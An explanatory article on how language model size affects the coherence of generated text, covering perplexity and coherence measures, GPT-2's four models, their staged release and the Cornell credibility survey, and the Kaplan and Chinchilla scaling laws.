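# Language model size and the coherence of generated text, from GPT-2 to 2026

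## What is a language model, and when is its text coherent?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It can write at any length by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, which was more than ten times the size of its predecessor and could produce several connected paragraphs. Later models have been far larger and have written far better. Researchers have argued since then about how much of the improvement comes from size and what the improvement implies for abilities other than writing.

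### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chang and Bergen's survey of more than 250 studies, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. Common words have their own tokens and rare words are split into pieces, so a fixed list of tokens can cover almost any text. The list usually has between 30,000 and 250,000 entries. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports 50,257 for GPT-2.

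A language model calculates probabilities from the tokens it is given. The numbers that govern this calculation are the model's parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-2 and most of its successors use the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100 of them. Each layer mixes in information from other positions in the text, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "loan". The last step converts the result into a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary.

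The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) explains the procedure with a toy model that has only the letters h, e, l and o and has to learn the word "hello". After the letter h, the untrained model scores the possible next letters at 1.0 for h, 2.2 for e, −3.0 for l and 4.1 for o. The standard way to convert these scores to probabilities is to raise the constant e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each score, then divide each result by their total. This gives about 84 percent for the letter o and 13 percent for the letter e, which is the correct one. The training program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the probability of the correct letter, and moves each parameter slightly that way. It repeats this many times, letter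 by letter. The two l's in "hello" show why context matters. The first is followed by another l and the second by an o, so a model that used only the latest letter could not get both right.

The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and almost any writing can serve as training data. The models in Chang and Bergen's survey were trained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, because the model repeats its calculation for each token.

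### Loss and perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by running it on held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Suppose a model treats whole words as tokens and gives the five words of "The dog buried its bone" the following probabilities, each based on the words before it.

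| Next word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| dog | 1/32 | 3.47 |
| buried | 1/64 | 4.16 |
| its | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| bone | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 10.40, and dividing by five gives a loss of 2.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.08, or 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words at each step. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, 1 in 32,768. Since 32,768 is 8 to the fifth power, this gives the same perplexity.

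Both numbers rise sharply if the model gives even one word in the text a very low probability. If it had given "bone" one chance in 1,024 and the other words the same probabilities as before, the loss would have been 3.33 and the perplexity almost 28.

Perplexities are comparable only when they are measured on the same text and in the same unit. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) reported results both per character and per word on a set of newspaper articles. One of its networks improved from 1.32 to 1.24 bits per character, a seemingly small change that is equivalent to a fall in perplexity per word from 167 to 124.

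### From probabilities to text

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. To generate new text, a program picks a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, appends it, and feeds the lengthened text back into the model. Graves compared this to dreaming, since the network processes its own output as if it were real data. A mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction. The result also depends on the rule for picking tokens, called the sampling method. The same model can produce varied prose under one rule and endless repetition under another.

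A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it simply continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because some texts, such as exam papers, list one question after another. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The two usual steps, as Chang and Bergen describe them, are further training on human-written examples of good responses and then reinforcement learning that rewards responses people are predicted to prefer. GPT-2 was a base model, while the chatbots of 2026 have all had extensive post-training. Comparing them mixes the effects of size and post-training, so the clearest evidence on size comes from families of base models that differ in little else.

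### Fluent, coherent, true

Writers on this subject use "coherence" loosely. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021), a paper on measuring stories, notes that the word can refer to mere readability, while a story also needs a plot whose events make sense together. It helps to distinguish fluency from local and global coherence. A text is fluent if its sentences are grammatical and naturally worded. It is locally coherent if each sentence follows sensibly from those just before it, and globally coherent if its topic, facts and structure stay consistent throughout. The following invented passage is fluent and locally coherent but not globally coherent.

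> Marta had lived alone in the lighthouse since her brother drowned. Every evening she climbed the stairs to light the lamp. The lamp had belonged to her grandfather, who repaired clocks in the city. Clocks were expensive there, so most people told the time by the trams. The trams ran late that winter, and Marta's brother complained about them over breakfast. She passed him the butter and said that she had never seen the sea.

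A passage can be incoherent even if any two neighbouring sentences would pass in a novel. Over six sentences, for example, a dead man may eat breakfast, a lighthouse keeper may turn out never to have seen the sea, and the story may change subject to the price of clocks.

A real conversational program from 2015, cited in *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016), said it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Either reply is fine alone, but together they are contradictory. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current generators still commonly produce fluent prose with contradictions, reversed causes and drifting topics.

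Factual accuracy is also separate from coherence. An encyclopedia entry that wrongly dated the Battle of Waterloo to 1825, and calculated every other date from that year, would be coherent but inaccurate. A shuffled list of true statements would be accurate but incoherent. Better grammar is weak evidence of coherence or accuracy. Chang and Bergen found that models learn grammatical rules fairly robustly and early in training, and that their grammar generally improves with model size and the amount of training data. Yet even models with hundreds of billions of parameters remained prone to false statements and errors of common sense.

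### What the measures catch and miss

Held-out perplexity is precise and takes little compute, and most research on model size relies on it. Its first weakness is that it measures only how well the model predicts human writing, so a model that gets stuck repeating itself when it generates text can still have an excellent perplexity. Its second weakness is that it averages over all tokens, and most tokens can be guessed from the few words before them.

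Paperno and colleagues built LAMBADA to test the prediction of words that depend on a whole passage, not just its last sentence. They took passages from unpublished novels, each with an average of four to five sentences of context and a final sentence missing its last word. They discarded passages whose last word simple language models predicted easily, then showed a random sample of the rest to one paid online worker and then a second, keeping a passage only if both guessed the exact word. Other people then saw only the final sentence, and the passage was kept only if ten guesses were all wrong. About one passage in 25 passed, leaving 10,022. In one of them, a character sits in the shade with buttered toast, fresh fruit and cold water, and the last sentence says that it almost made up for the lack of ____. Readers of the whole passage answer "coffee", a word that doesn't appear earlier in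 it.

None of the models that Paperno and colleagues tried in 2016 got 1 percent of the LAMBADA passages right. The same models did well on unfiltered passages from the same novels, which hid their almost complete failure to use the wider context. The best of them, a recurrent network (a design that carries a running summary of the text forward from word to word), correctly predicted the last word in 22 percent of the unfiltered passages and in none of the LAMBADA ones. Its perplexity on the missing word was 149 for the unfiltered passages and 5,357 for LAMBADA.

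LAMBADA has limits. Its passages run to about 75 tokens, so a high score doesn't show that a model can stay consistent over pages. The missing word has already appeared in more than 80 percent of the passages, and nearly half of the missing words are names, so the test depends heavily on tracking who is in the scene. Even so, picking a random capitalised word from the passage succeeds only 7 percent of the time. The test also asks for only a single word, which a model could supply and still write text like the story of Marta.

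Other measures evaluate the text a model writes. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, measure two ways in which a model's output can differ from human text. The model may write things that people would not, such as the same sentence five times, or it may leave out much of what people write. They collect thousands of human and machine texts and use a language model to turn each into a list of numbers that reflects its features. They then sort the lists into about 500 clusters of similar texts. The fraction of all human texts that falls in each cluster gives a distribution P, and the same calculation for machine texts gives a distribution Q.

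The usual way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|Q), which adds up P × log(P/Q) over the clusters. It is infinite if any cluster contains human texts but no machine texts. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distribution with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. KL(Q|R) then measures how much of the machine text is unlike human text, and KL(P|R) measures how much of the variety in human text the machine text lacks. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the two values trace a curve. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve after rescaling, and a score of 1 means that P and Q are identical. The largest GPT-2 scored 0.02 when the program always took the most likely token, which leads to loops, and 0.94 with a better sampling method. Held-out perplexity is the same in both cases because the model is the same.

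Across eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method, MAUVE ranked the outputs much as human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for how human-like the text seemed and 0.86 for how sensible. But it detects broken logic poorly. Liu and colleagues had a language model edit 500 human-written passages, inserting contradictions in some versions and only paraphrasing in others. They measured how far each metric moved, in units of its normal variation between samples of human text. With GPT-2 supplying the features, as in the original method, MAUVE's underlying divergence moved by 27.6 for the contradictions and 27.3 for the paraphrases. Perplexity, computed with GPT-2 on the edited passages, did no better, moving by 1.1 for the contradictions and 1.4 for the paraphrases. Liu and colleagues propose a new metric that does separate the two. MAUVE probably correlated well with raters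 because the GPT-2 outputs differed so visibly in other respects that a metric could rank them correctly without detecting contradictions.

Human readers can also judge generated text. In the study by Pillutla and colleagues, 214 online raters chose between two continuations of the same opening, with 90 choices for each of 36 pairings. Raters can in principle notice any flaw, but they answer the question they are asked, and the text they find more natural may not be the more consistent one. They are also expensive and sometimes disagree with one another. Long texts are especially hard for them to judge, so this study stopped at 256 tokens, well short of the length at which global coherence becomes difficult. Detection tests instead ask readers whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A result near chance means that readers could not reliably tell the difference, which is good evidence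 of fluency. It is weaker evidence of global coherence, since someone reading quickly may not notice that the brother at breakfast is the one who drowned, and it is very little evidence that the text is true.

### Generated text before GPT-2

Before 2019 most machine-written prose came from recurrent networks, and it quickly became incoherent. In 2013 Graves trained one with 21 million parameters on Wikipedia. It learned to close brackets, lay out an article with headings and lists, and coin plausible names such as "Lochroom River", but he wrote that its output "does not make sense beyond the level of short phrases". Karpathy's imitation Shakespeare of 2015 had speakers and verse lines but almost no meaning. In 2016 *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, by Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, used a larger network to cut the best perplexity of a single model on a standard benchmark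 from 51.3 to 30.0, and some of its sample sentences could have come from a newspaper. The network had 1.04 billion parameters, but about 820 million of them were in the final layer, which scored a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. The benchmark also consisted of shuffled single sentences, so no model could learn from it how one sentence leads to another. As late as May 2018, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin wrote in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* that networks had modelled sentences successfully but that "accurately modeling several paragraphs is an open problem". A month later OpenAI released the first GPT, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, in unbroken stretches of 512 tokens, and chose books over the shuffled benchmark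 because books preserve long-range structure. They then fine-tuned the model for its intended uses, such as answering exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, rather than for writing.

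## What did GPT-2 show in 2019?

GPT-2 kept the first GPT's basic design and training task, but it was more than ten times larger and was trained on more than ten times as much text. So comparing the two generations can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. But Radford and colleagues also trained three smaller models on the same text as GPT-2, and the differences among all four models come mostly from size.

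### Four models and one dataset

Radford and colleagues wanted a large and varied collection of text, so they turned to the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was big enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible. Paying people to pick out the good ones would have cost too much, so the researchers relied on the votes of users on the discussion site Reddit. They collected every outside link that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of other users' approval, which gave them 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

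They left out links created after December 2017. They also left out Wikipedia, because many standard tests draw on it. OpenAI's report on how it published GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists Blogspot, GitHub, the *New York Times*, the BBC and eBay among the 15 largest sources. This mixture helps explain why the model could continue a news story, a fashion blog or a page of software advice in roughly the right style.

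The four models differ in their number of layers and in their width, which is how many numbers represent each token. All of them can take in 1,024 tokens at once, twice as many as the first GPT. Radford and colleagues adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each model.

| Layers | Width | Size in the 2019 paper | Corrected size |
|---|---|---|---|
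| 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million |
| 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million |
| 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 774 million |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 1,558 million (usually "1.5 billion") |

The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI later explained in its code repository, *GPT-2*, that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". The new counts follow from the models' dimensions. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in the part that mixes information between positions and 8d² in the part that then processes each position separately. The model also stores d numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and for each of its 1,024 positions. For the smallest model, d is 768. Its 12 layers have about 85 million parameters, the vocabulary adds 38.6 million and the positions add 0.8 million, for a total of 124.4 million. The same calculation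 gives 355, 774 and 1,558 million for the other three.

Each of the old parameter counts is too low by roughly 9,700 times the model's width. The first GPT's vocabulary had about 9,700 fewer tokens than GPT-2's, which would produce this shortfall, so someone most likely used the old vocabulary when counting. Many papers from 2019 use the old counts, so "117M" and "124M" usually refer to the same model.

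### Better predictions at every size

Radford and colleagues tested the models on eight standard datasets without training them on those datasets, which is called zero-shot testing. The largest model set a new record on seven. Three of the datasets illustrate the pattern: LAMBADA; WikiText-103, made up of whole Wikipedia articles; and One Billion Word, the benchmark of shuffled sentences that Jozefowicz and colleagues had used.

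| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 35.13 | 45.99% | 37.50 | 75.20 |
| 355M | 15.60 | 55.48% | 26.37 | 55.72 |
| 774M | 10.87 | 60.12% | 22.05 | 44.58 |
| 1.5B | 8.63 | 63.24% | 17.48 | 42.16 |
| Best earlier result | 99.8 | 59.23% | 18.3 | 21.8 |

Every column improves with each increase in model size. From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity fell by a factor of 4.1 on LAMBADA, 2.1 on WikiText-103 and 1.8 on One Billion Word. The gain was largest on LAMBADA, which depends most on earlier sentences, and smallest on One Billion Word, which provides no earlier sentences. This fits with larger models making better use of context, although the three datasets also differ in other ways.

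One Billion Word was the only dataset on which GPT-2 set no record, and it missed by a wide margin. Radford and colleagues thought the likely causes were the shuffling of its sentences and its size, which gave models trained on it directly plenty to learn from. GPT-2 did set a record on WikiText-103, but by less than one point of perplexity. Test datasets of this kind often contain artefacts such as detached punctuation, which are rare on ordinary web pages, and the researchers wrote conversion rules to undo them. These rules lowered GPT-2's perplexities by 2.5 to 5 points, more than its margin on WikiText-103. However, the previous record-holder had trained on WikiText-103 and GPT-2 had not.

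The LAMBADA accuracy of 63.24 percent also depended on a filter that ruled out stop words, which are very common words like "the" and "of". Without it, GPT-2 got 52.66 percent. Radford and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers were words that could have come next but could not have ended the sentence. A person taking the test knows that the missing word is the last one, but GPT-2 was not given this information, so the researchers added the filter to compensate.

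Whether 52.66 or 63.24 percent is the fairer number depends on the comparison. The earlier record of 59.23 percent came from a system that could choose only among words already in the passage, a bigger hint than the filter. Language models without such a restriction had reached 19 percent. GPT-2's perplexity of 8.63, which doesn't depend on the filter, was far below the previous best of 99.8. Its accuracy was still far below that of human readers, which OpenAI put at over 95 percent.

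GPT-2's training set, WebText, contained 8 million web pages and might have included some of the test passages. Radford and colleagues searched it for every run of eight words in the test sets. On average, 1.2 percent of the runs in a LAMBADA passage also appeared in WebText. When they dropped every passage with any overlap, perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. The search would have missed paraphrases, but these are unlikely to have mattered much because LAMBADA comes from unpublished novels. The other datasets overlapped with WebText by between 1 and 6 percent, generally less than with their own training sets.

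The same method shows that copying can't account for GPT-2's fluency. Most of the samples that the researchers checked shared less than 1 percent of their eight-word runs with the training data, while the median for real web pages that the model had never seen was 2.6 percent. GPT-2 had memorized some famous texts, though. The Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in WebText, and given its first sentence and a half, the model could reproduce the speech if the program always took the most likely token.

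### Why "still underfits" mattered

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Its loss then keeps falling on the training text but stalls or rises on held-out text. A model underfits when it has yet to capture learnable patterns, even in its training text.

Radford and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on WebText's training pages with its perplexity on held-out pages. The two were close for every model and fell together as size increased, and the researchers concluded that even their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, "still underfits WebText". If it had memorised much of the collection, its perplexity would have been much lower on the training pages than on the held-out pages. Because it was not, a larger model could be expected to learn more from the same 40 gigabytes of text. Held-out perplexity was also still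 falling with further training, so the existing models could have improved too.

The results suggested that larger models would do better, but four models can't show how much a network ten times larger would gain. Underfitting also doesn't show whether lower perplexity will make prose more coherent. OpenAI expected more computing power and data to bring further progress, including on question answering, translation and summarisation, which GPT-2 did only in a rudimentary way.

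### What the models wrote

The best-known GPT-2 text is a news story about unicorns, which Radford and colleagues chose from ten samples. A person wrote the opening, in which a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. The model continued for nine paragraphs, adding a named biologist, quotations and a theory of the animals' origin. The continuation reads like a news report and stays on topic, but it contradicts itself. It calls the unicorns "four-horned" immediately after naming them for their distinctive horn, and it says a mystery about them has been solved after almost two centuries, although they have just been discovered.

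"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also includes unselected samples, which are better evidence than selected ones. For each of five random held-out web pages, the smallest and largest models received 768 tokens and wrote the next 256. The program drew each token from the 40 that the model gave the highest probabilities, a method called top-k sampling, with k = 40.

One page was about the history of Spain and broke off at a heading on the Reconquista, the Christian conquest of Muslim Spain. The smallest model's continuation puts the Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC, under an emperor of Naples whose successors include a King Alfred II of Sweden. The largest model's continuation keeps to Muslims, Christians and the fall of Granada, and it gets the final date, 1492, right. But it has a Ferdinand IX winning the Battle of Poitiers in 1189, and dates the Reconquista first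 to the 1090s and later to 1229 onward.

Another page listed soldiers in a company of the American Civil War and stopped in the middle of an entry on a deserter named Collins, born in New York State. In the smallest model's continuation, Collins leaves the army, returns to his company, studies engineering and goes home to England. The text then jumps to a news report about Syria, which isn't strictly an error because the model had first marked the end of the document. In the largest model's continuation, a single sentence has Collins condemned to death for desertion and still on active duty. The text then moves on to the next man in the company, as the original would have done. He is a captain, born in 1829 "during the Revolution", and is later promoted to second lieutenant, which is a lower rank than captain.

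In both pairs, the larger model is better at keeping to the page's subject and format, but not much better at keeping facts consistent. The difference is less clear in other pairs. Asked to continue an explanation of the video game Pac-Man, the largest model wrote fluently about a "safe house" whose doors players open with the space bar, but the game has no such house. Five pairs are too few to measure the improvement in global coherence, but they suggest that it was real but partial.

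When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, it reported that about half of the largest model's samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Its failures included repetition, sudden changes of topic and impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI chose the published samples by hand, though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". The figure of one half is an informal estimate, since OpenAI didn't define "reasonable" or publish a count. OpenAI also gave no matching figure for the smaller models, so the estimate doesn't show the effect of size.

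Solaiman and colleagues compared model sizes more systematically by training a simple program to separate GPT-2's output from real WebText pages using only the frequencies of words and word pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. When GPT-2 sampled freely from its probabilities, the program was right 88 percent of the time for the 124M model and 74 percent for the 1.5B model. With top-k sampling, the figures were 97 and 93 percent. Larger models evidently produced word frequencies closer to those of human writing, and the sampling method made as much difference as size did. But a program that counts word pairs can't detect that a captain has become a second lieutenant, so these results measure wording rather than coherence over a whole text.

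### A release in four stages

OpenAI at first published only the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse, and it reasoned that the danger grew with the quality of the text. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI didn't release the models together because performance, including "the reliability of generating coherent text", tended to improve with size. Staggering the releases gave OpenAI time to study how people used one model before it published the next.

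The 355M model followed in May 2019. OpenAI judged that users could get coherent text from it less easily than from the 1.5B model, and that its potential for misuse was substantially lower. The company also considered how soon others could build the same thing. The 774M model came out in August and the 1.5B model in November.

To learn whether readers would believe the text, OpenAI gave early access to Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. In their first experiments, people picked out the most convincing stories, as a propagandist might. One discarded story about North Korea broke off for several paragraphs about Easter cakes and chocolate chip pancakes. The stories they kept could also wander. For one experiment, two people ranked stories by the 1.5B model on criteria that included staying on topic, yet a top-ranked story about migrants at the Mexican border ends with a meeting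 held by the president of Ukraine.

Even so, OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about releasing models. In a later summary of the hand-picked stories, Solaiman and colleagues put credibility at about 66 percent for the 355M model and around 75 percent for the two larger models, which were not statistically different from the real article.

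### The Cornell survey

Hand-picking hides differences between models, because even a weak model sometimes produces a good story. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain therefore ran a survey using stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models. All 900 continued the same opening sentence, from a *New York Times* article in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations warns the United States about its seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A short program deleted advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences, and changed nothing else.

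About 200 people per model, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on separate scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale. The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. On the original scale, the average rating rose from 2.7 to just under 3, where 3 means "somewhat" believable, accurate or clear.

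The readers' comments show that a story could seem credible without being coherent. Many readers wrote that they could not follow a logical thread. One complained that a 355M story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and another said that a 774M story "contradicted itself many times". Yet nobody suggested that the author might not be human. Solaiman and colleagues report that people often explained errors away if the story as a whole seemed plausible, and that ratings of accuracy varied more between models than ratings of believability or clarity. The credibility scores may therefore understate how much the text improved.

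### Did the returns diminish?

The first increase in model size raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19, although the two increases were similar (2.2-fold and 2.0-fold in number of parameters). Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the survey "highlighted the diminishing returns to larger models" for human detection, but the data are too weak to support that conclusion.

Kreps and McCain found no statistically significant difference between the two largest models, but their sample may have been too small to detect one. The *Appendix* (2020) to their study reports how closely the three ratings agreed, and those figures imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With 199 and 207 readers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second step then runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, and the interval for the first step from about 0.3 to 1.0. The gap between the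 steps is 0.46, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so the second step may have been smaller than the first or the same size.

Kreps and McCain also suggested that the largest model's advantage lay in its best stories. Nineteen people who read its stories gave the highest rating on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. A difference of five people in groups of 200 could easily be due to chance.

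The survey left out the 124M model, so its three sizes allow only two steps to be compared, and the missing step may have been the most informative. On LAMBADA, going from 124M to 355M added 9.5 percentage points of accuracy, more than the next two steps combined. Those added 4.6 and 3.1 points, which looks like a slowdown. On WikiText-103, however, the last step cut perplexity by 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for the step before it. Whether the gains were shrinking therefore depends on which measure of prediction is used.

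Kreps and McCain also surveyed readers about one model at a time, in order of size, instead of randomly assigning readers from a single pool to the models, so the groups could have differed in ways unrelated to the stories. This was probably a minor problem. The surveys for the 355M and 774M models ran on 16 October and the one for the 1.5B model on 17 October, so the news had little time to change. The share of readers with a college degree rose with model size, from 58 to 62 to 64 percent, and in another of the team's experiments graduates were less inclined to find stories credible. If that had any effect here, it slightly lowered the larger models' credibility ratings.

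A more serious problem is that nobody in the October survey read a real article. The earlier experiments had shown that most people don't give full marks even to the *New York Times*. If the original article would have scored a little over 7, the 1.5B model had almost no room to improve on this measure, however much better its writing became. All the stories also began with the same sentence about the same ship, so the result might have been different for a recipe or a short story.

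*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported the three sets of experiments. The article discloses that Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. In the October survey, readers found the 774M and 1.5B models' stories more credible than the 355M model's. The survey can't show that the benefits of size were running out at 1.5 billion parameters.

OpenAI nevertheless used it in that way when releasing the 1.5B model in November. It wrote that the increase in credibility over the 774M model "seems low", which made it more inclined to publish. OpenAI also had less reason to withhold the model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, so holding back the 1.5B model offered less and less protection.

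With the November release, anyone could run all four models. OpenAI had also published about 250,000 samples from each model under each of two sampling settings. Outside researchers could now compare models of different sizes trained on the same data, as Pillutla and colleagues did when they tested MAUVE.

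## How does prediction error fall as models and training data grow?

The four GPT-2 models covered only a 13-fold range of sizes. Later experiments covered a range of about two-million-fold and also varied the amount of training text. Prediction error, or loss, fell along curves smooth enough for researchers to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of much smaller ones. Each further improvement of the same size required a larger increase in model size or training text than the one before.

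### Power laws before GPT-2

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu trained networks on increasingly large portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. For each portion, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on held-out data. Their word-prediction models used between 0.1 and 40 percent of the One Billion Word benchmark, which consists of shuffled sentences.

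The loss of these models was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066. This is a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with the exponent as its slope. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.066, or about 0.955, whether the starting point is a million words or a hundred million. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. Halving the loss would take four times the data with an exponent of −0.5, but about 39,000 times the data with the measured exponent.

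A better network design lowered the error but hardly changed the slope of the line. Recurrent networks with two and four layers and a quite different recurrent design all improved at nearly the same rate, although the four-layer version was about 1.5 percent worse throughout. Hestness and colleagues expected the line to flatten at both ends, because a model with very little data can only guess and a model with enough data reaches errors that no model can avoid. None of the real applications they tested had reached that second limit.

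### Kaplan's laws and the case for size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported a larger study of Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They drew the training text from an extended version of WebText with 20 million documents and 23 billion tokens. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary and positions, and the training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

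"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reports separate power laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute, each valid when the other two are plentiful. For parameters, the law is L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters should therefore reach a loss of about 2.30, which is equivalent to a perplexity of about 10.

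| What grows | Exponent | Loss is multiplied by, after doubling | After a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Training compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A Transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. As the models grew, loss also fell on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, though it stayed higher there by a roughly constant amount.

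A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as the sum of two terms, (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76, where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of parameter updates so far, and N_c and S_c are constants. The exponent for updates is about ten times the exponent for size, so the second term quickly becomes small as training continues, while the first shrinks slowly as models grow and remains large. In this fit, reaching a given loss takes the least compute when a large model is trained only until its loss is about 10 percent above the level at which it would settle.

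Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By these estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues also saw that their three laws could not hold forever. Each implies that loss would eventually approach zero, which would mean predicting every word with certainty. The laws also contradict one another at large enough scales. Because their advice adds data so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, but warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten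 in either direction.

### Chinchilla and the case for data

Over the next two years, developers mostly made their models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that such models were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

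Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, but the three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore grow about equally, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both.

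In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens, and one the size of GPT-3 needs 3.7 trillion, about twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, which had four times the parameters. Chinchilla had a lower perplexity than Gopher on WikiText-103 (7.16 versus 7.75) and a higher accuracy on LAMBADA (77.4 versus 74.5 percent). Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large, was more likely to contain some of the test passages. But Chinchilla also did better on most of the other tests, including ones where they considered this less of a concern.

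Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan mainly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all models, whatever the length of training. If a schedule is meant for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high after 20 billion, and the loss at that point is worse than in a run planned to end there. Using these mid-run losses made short training look less effective than it is, which distorted the estimate of how much data each model size needs. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, mostly with over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million. This matters because the relationship between compute and the best model size curves slightly as models grow.

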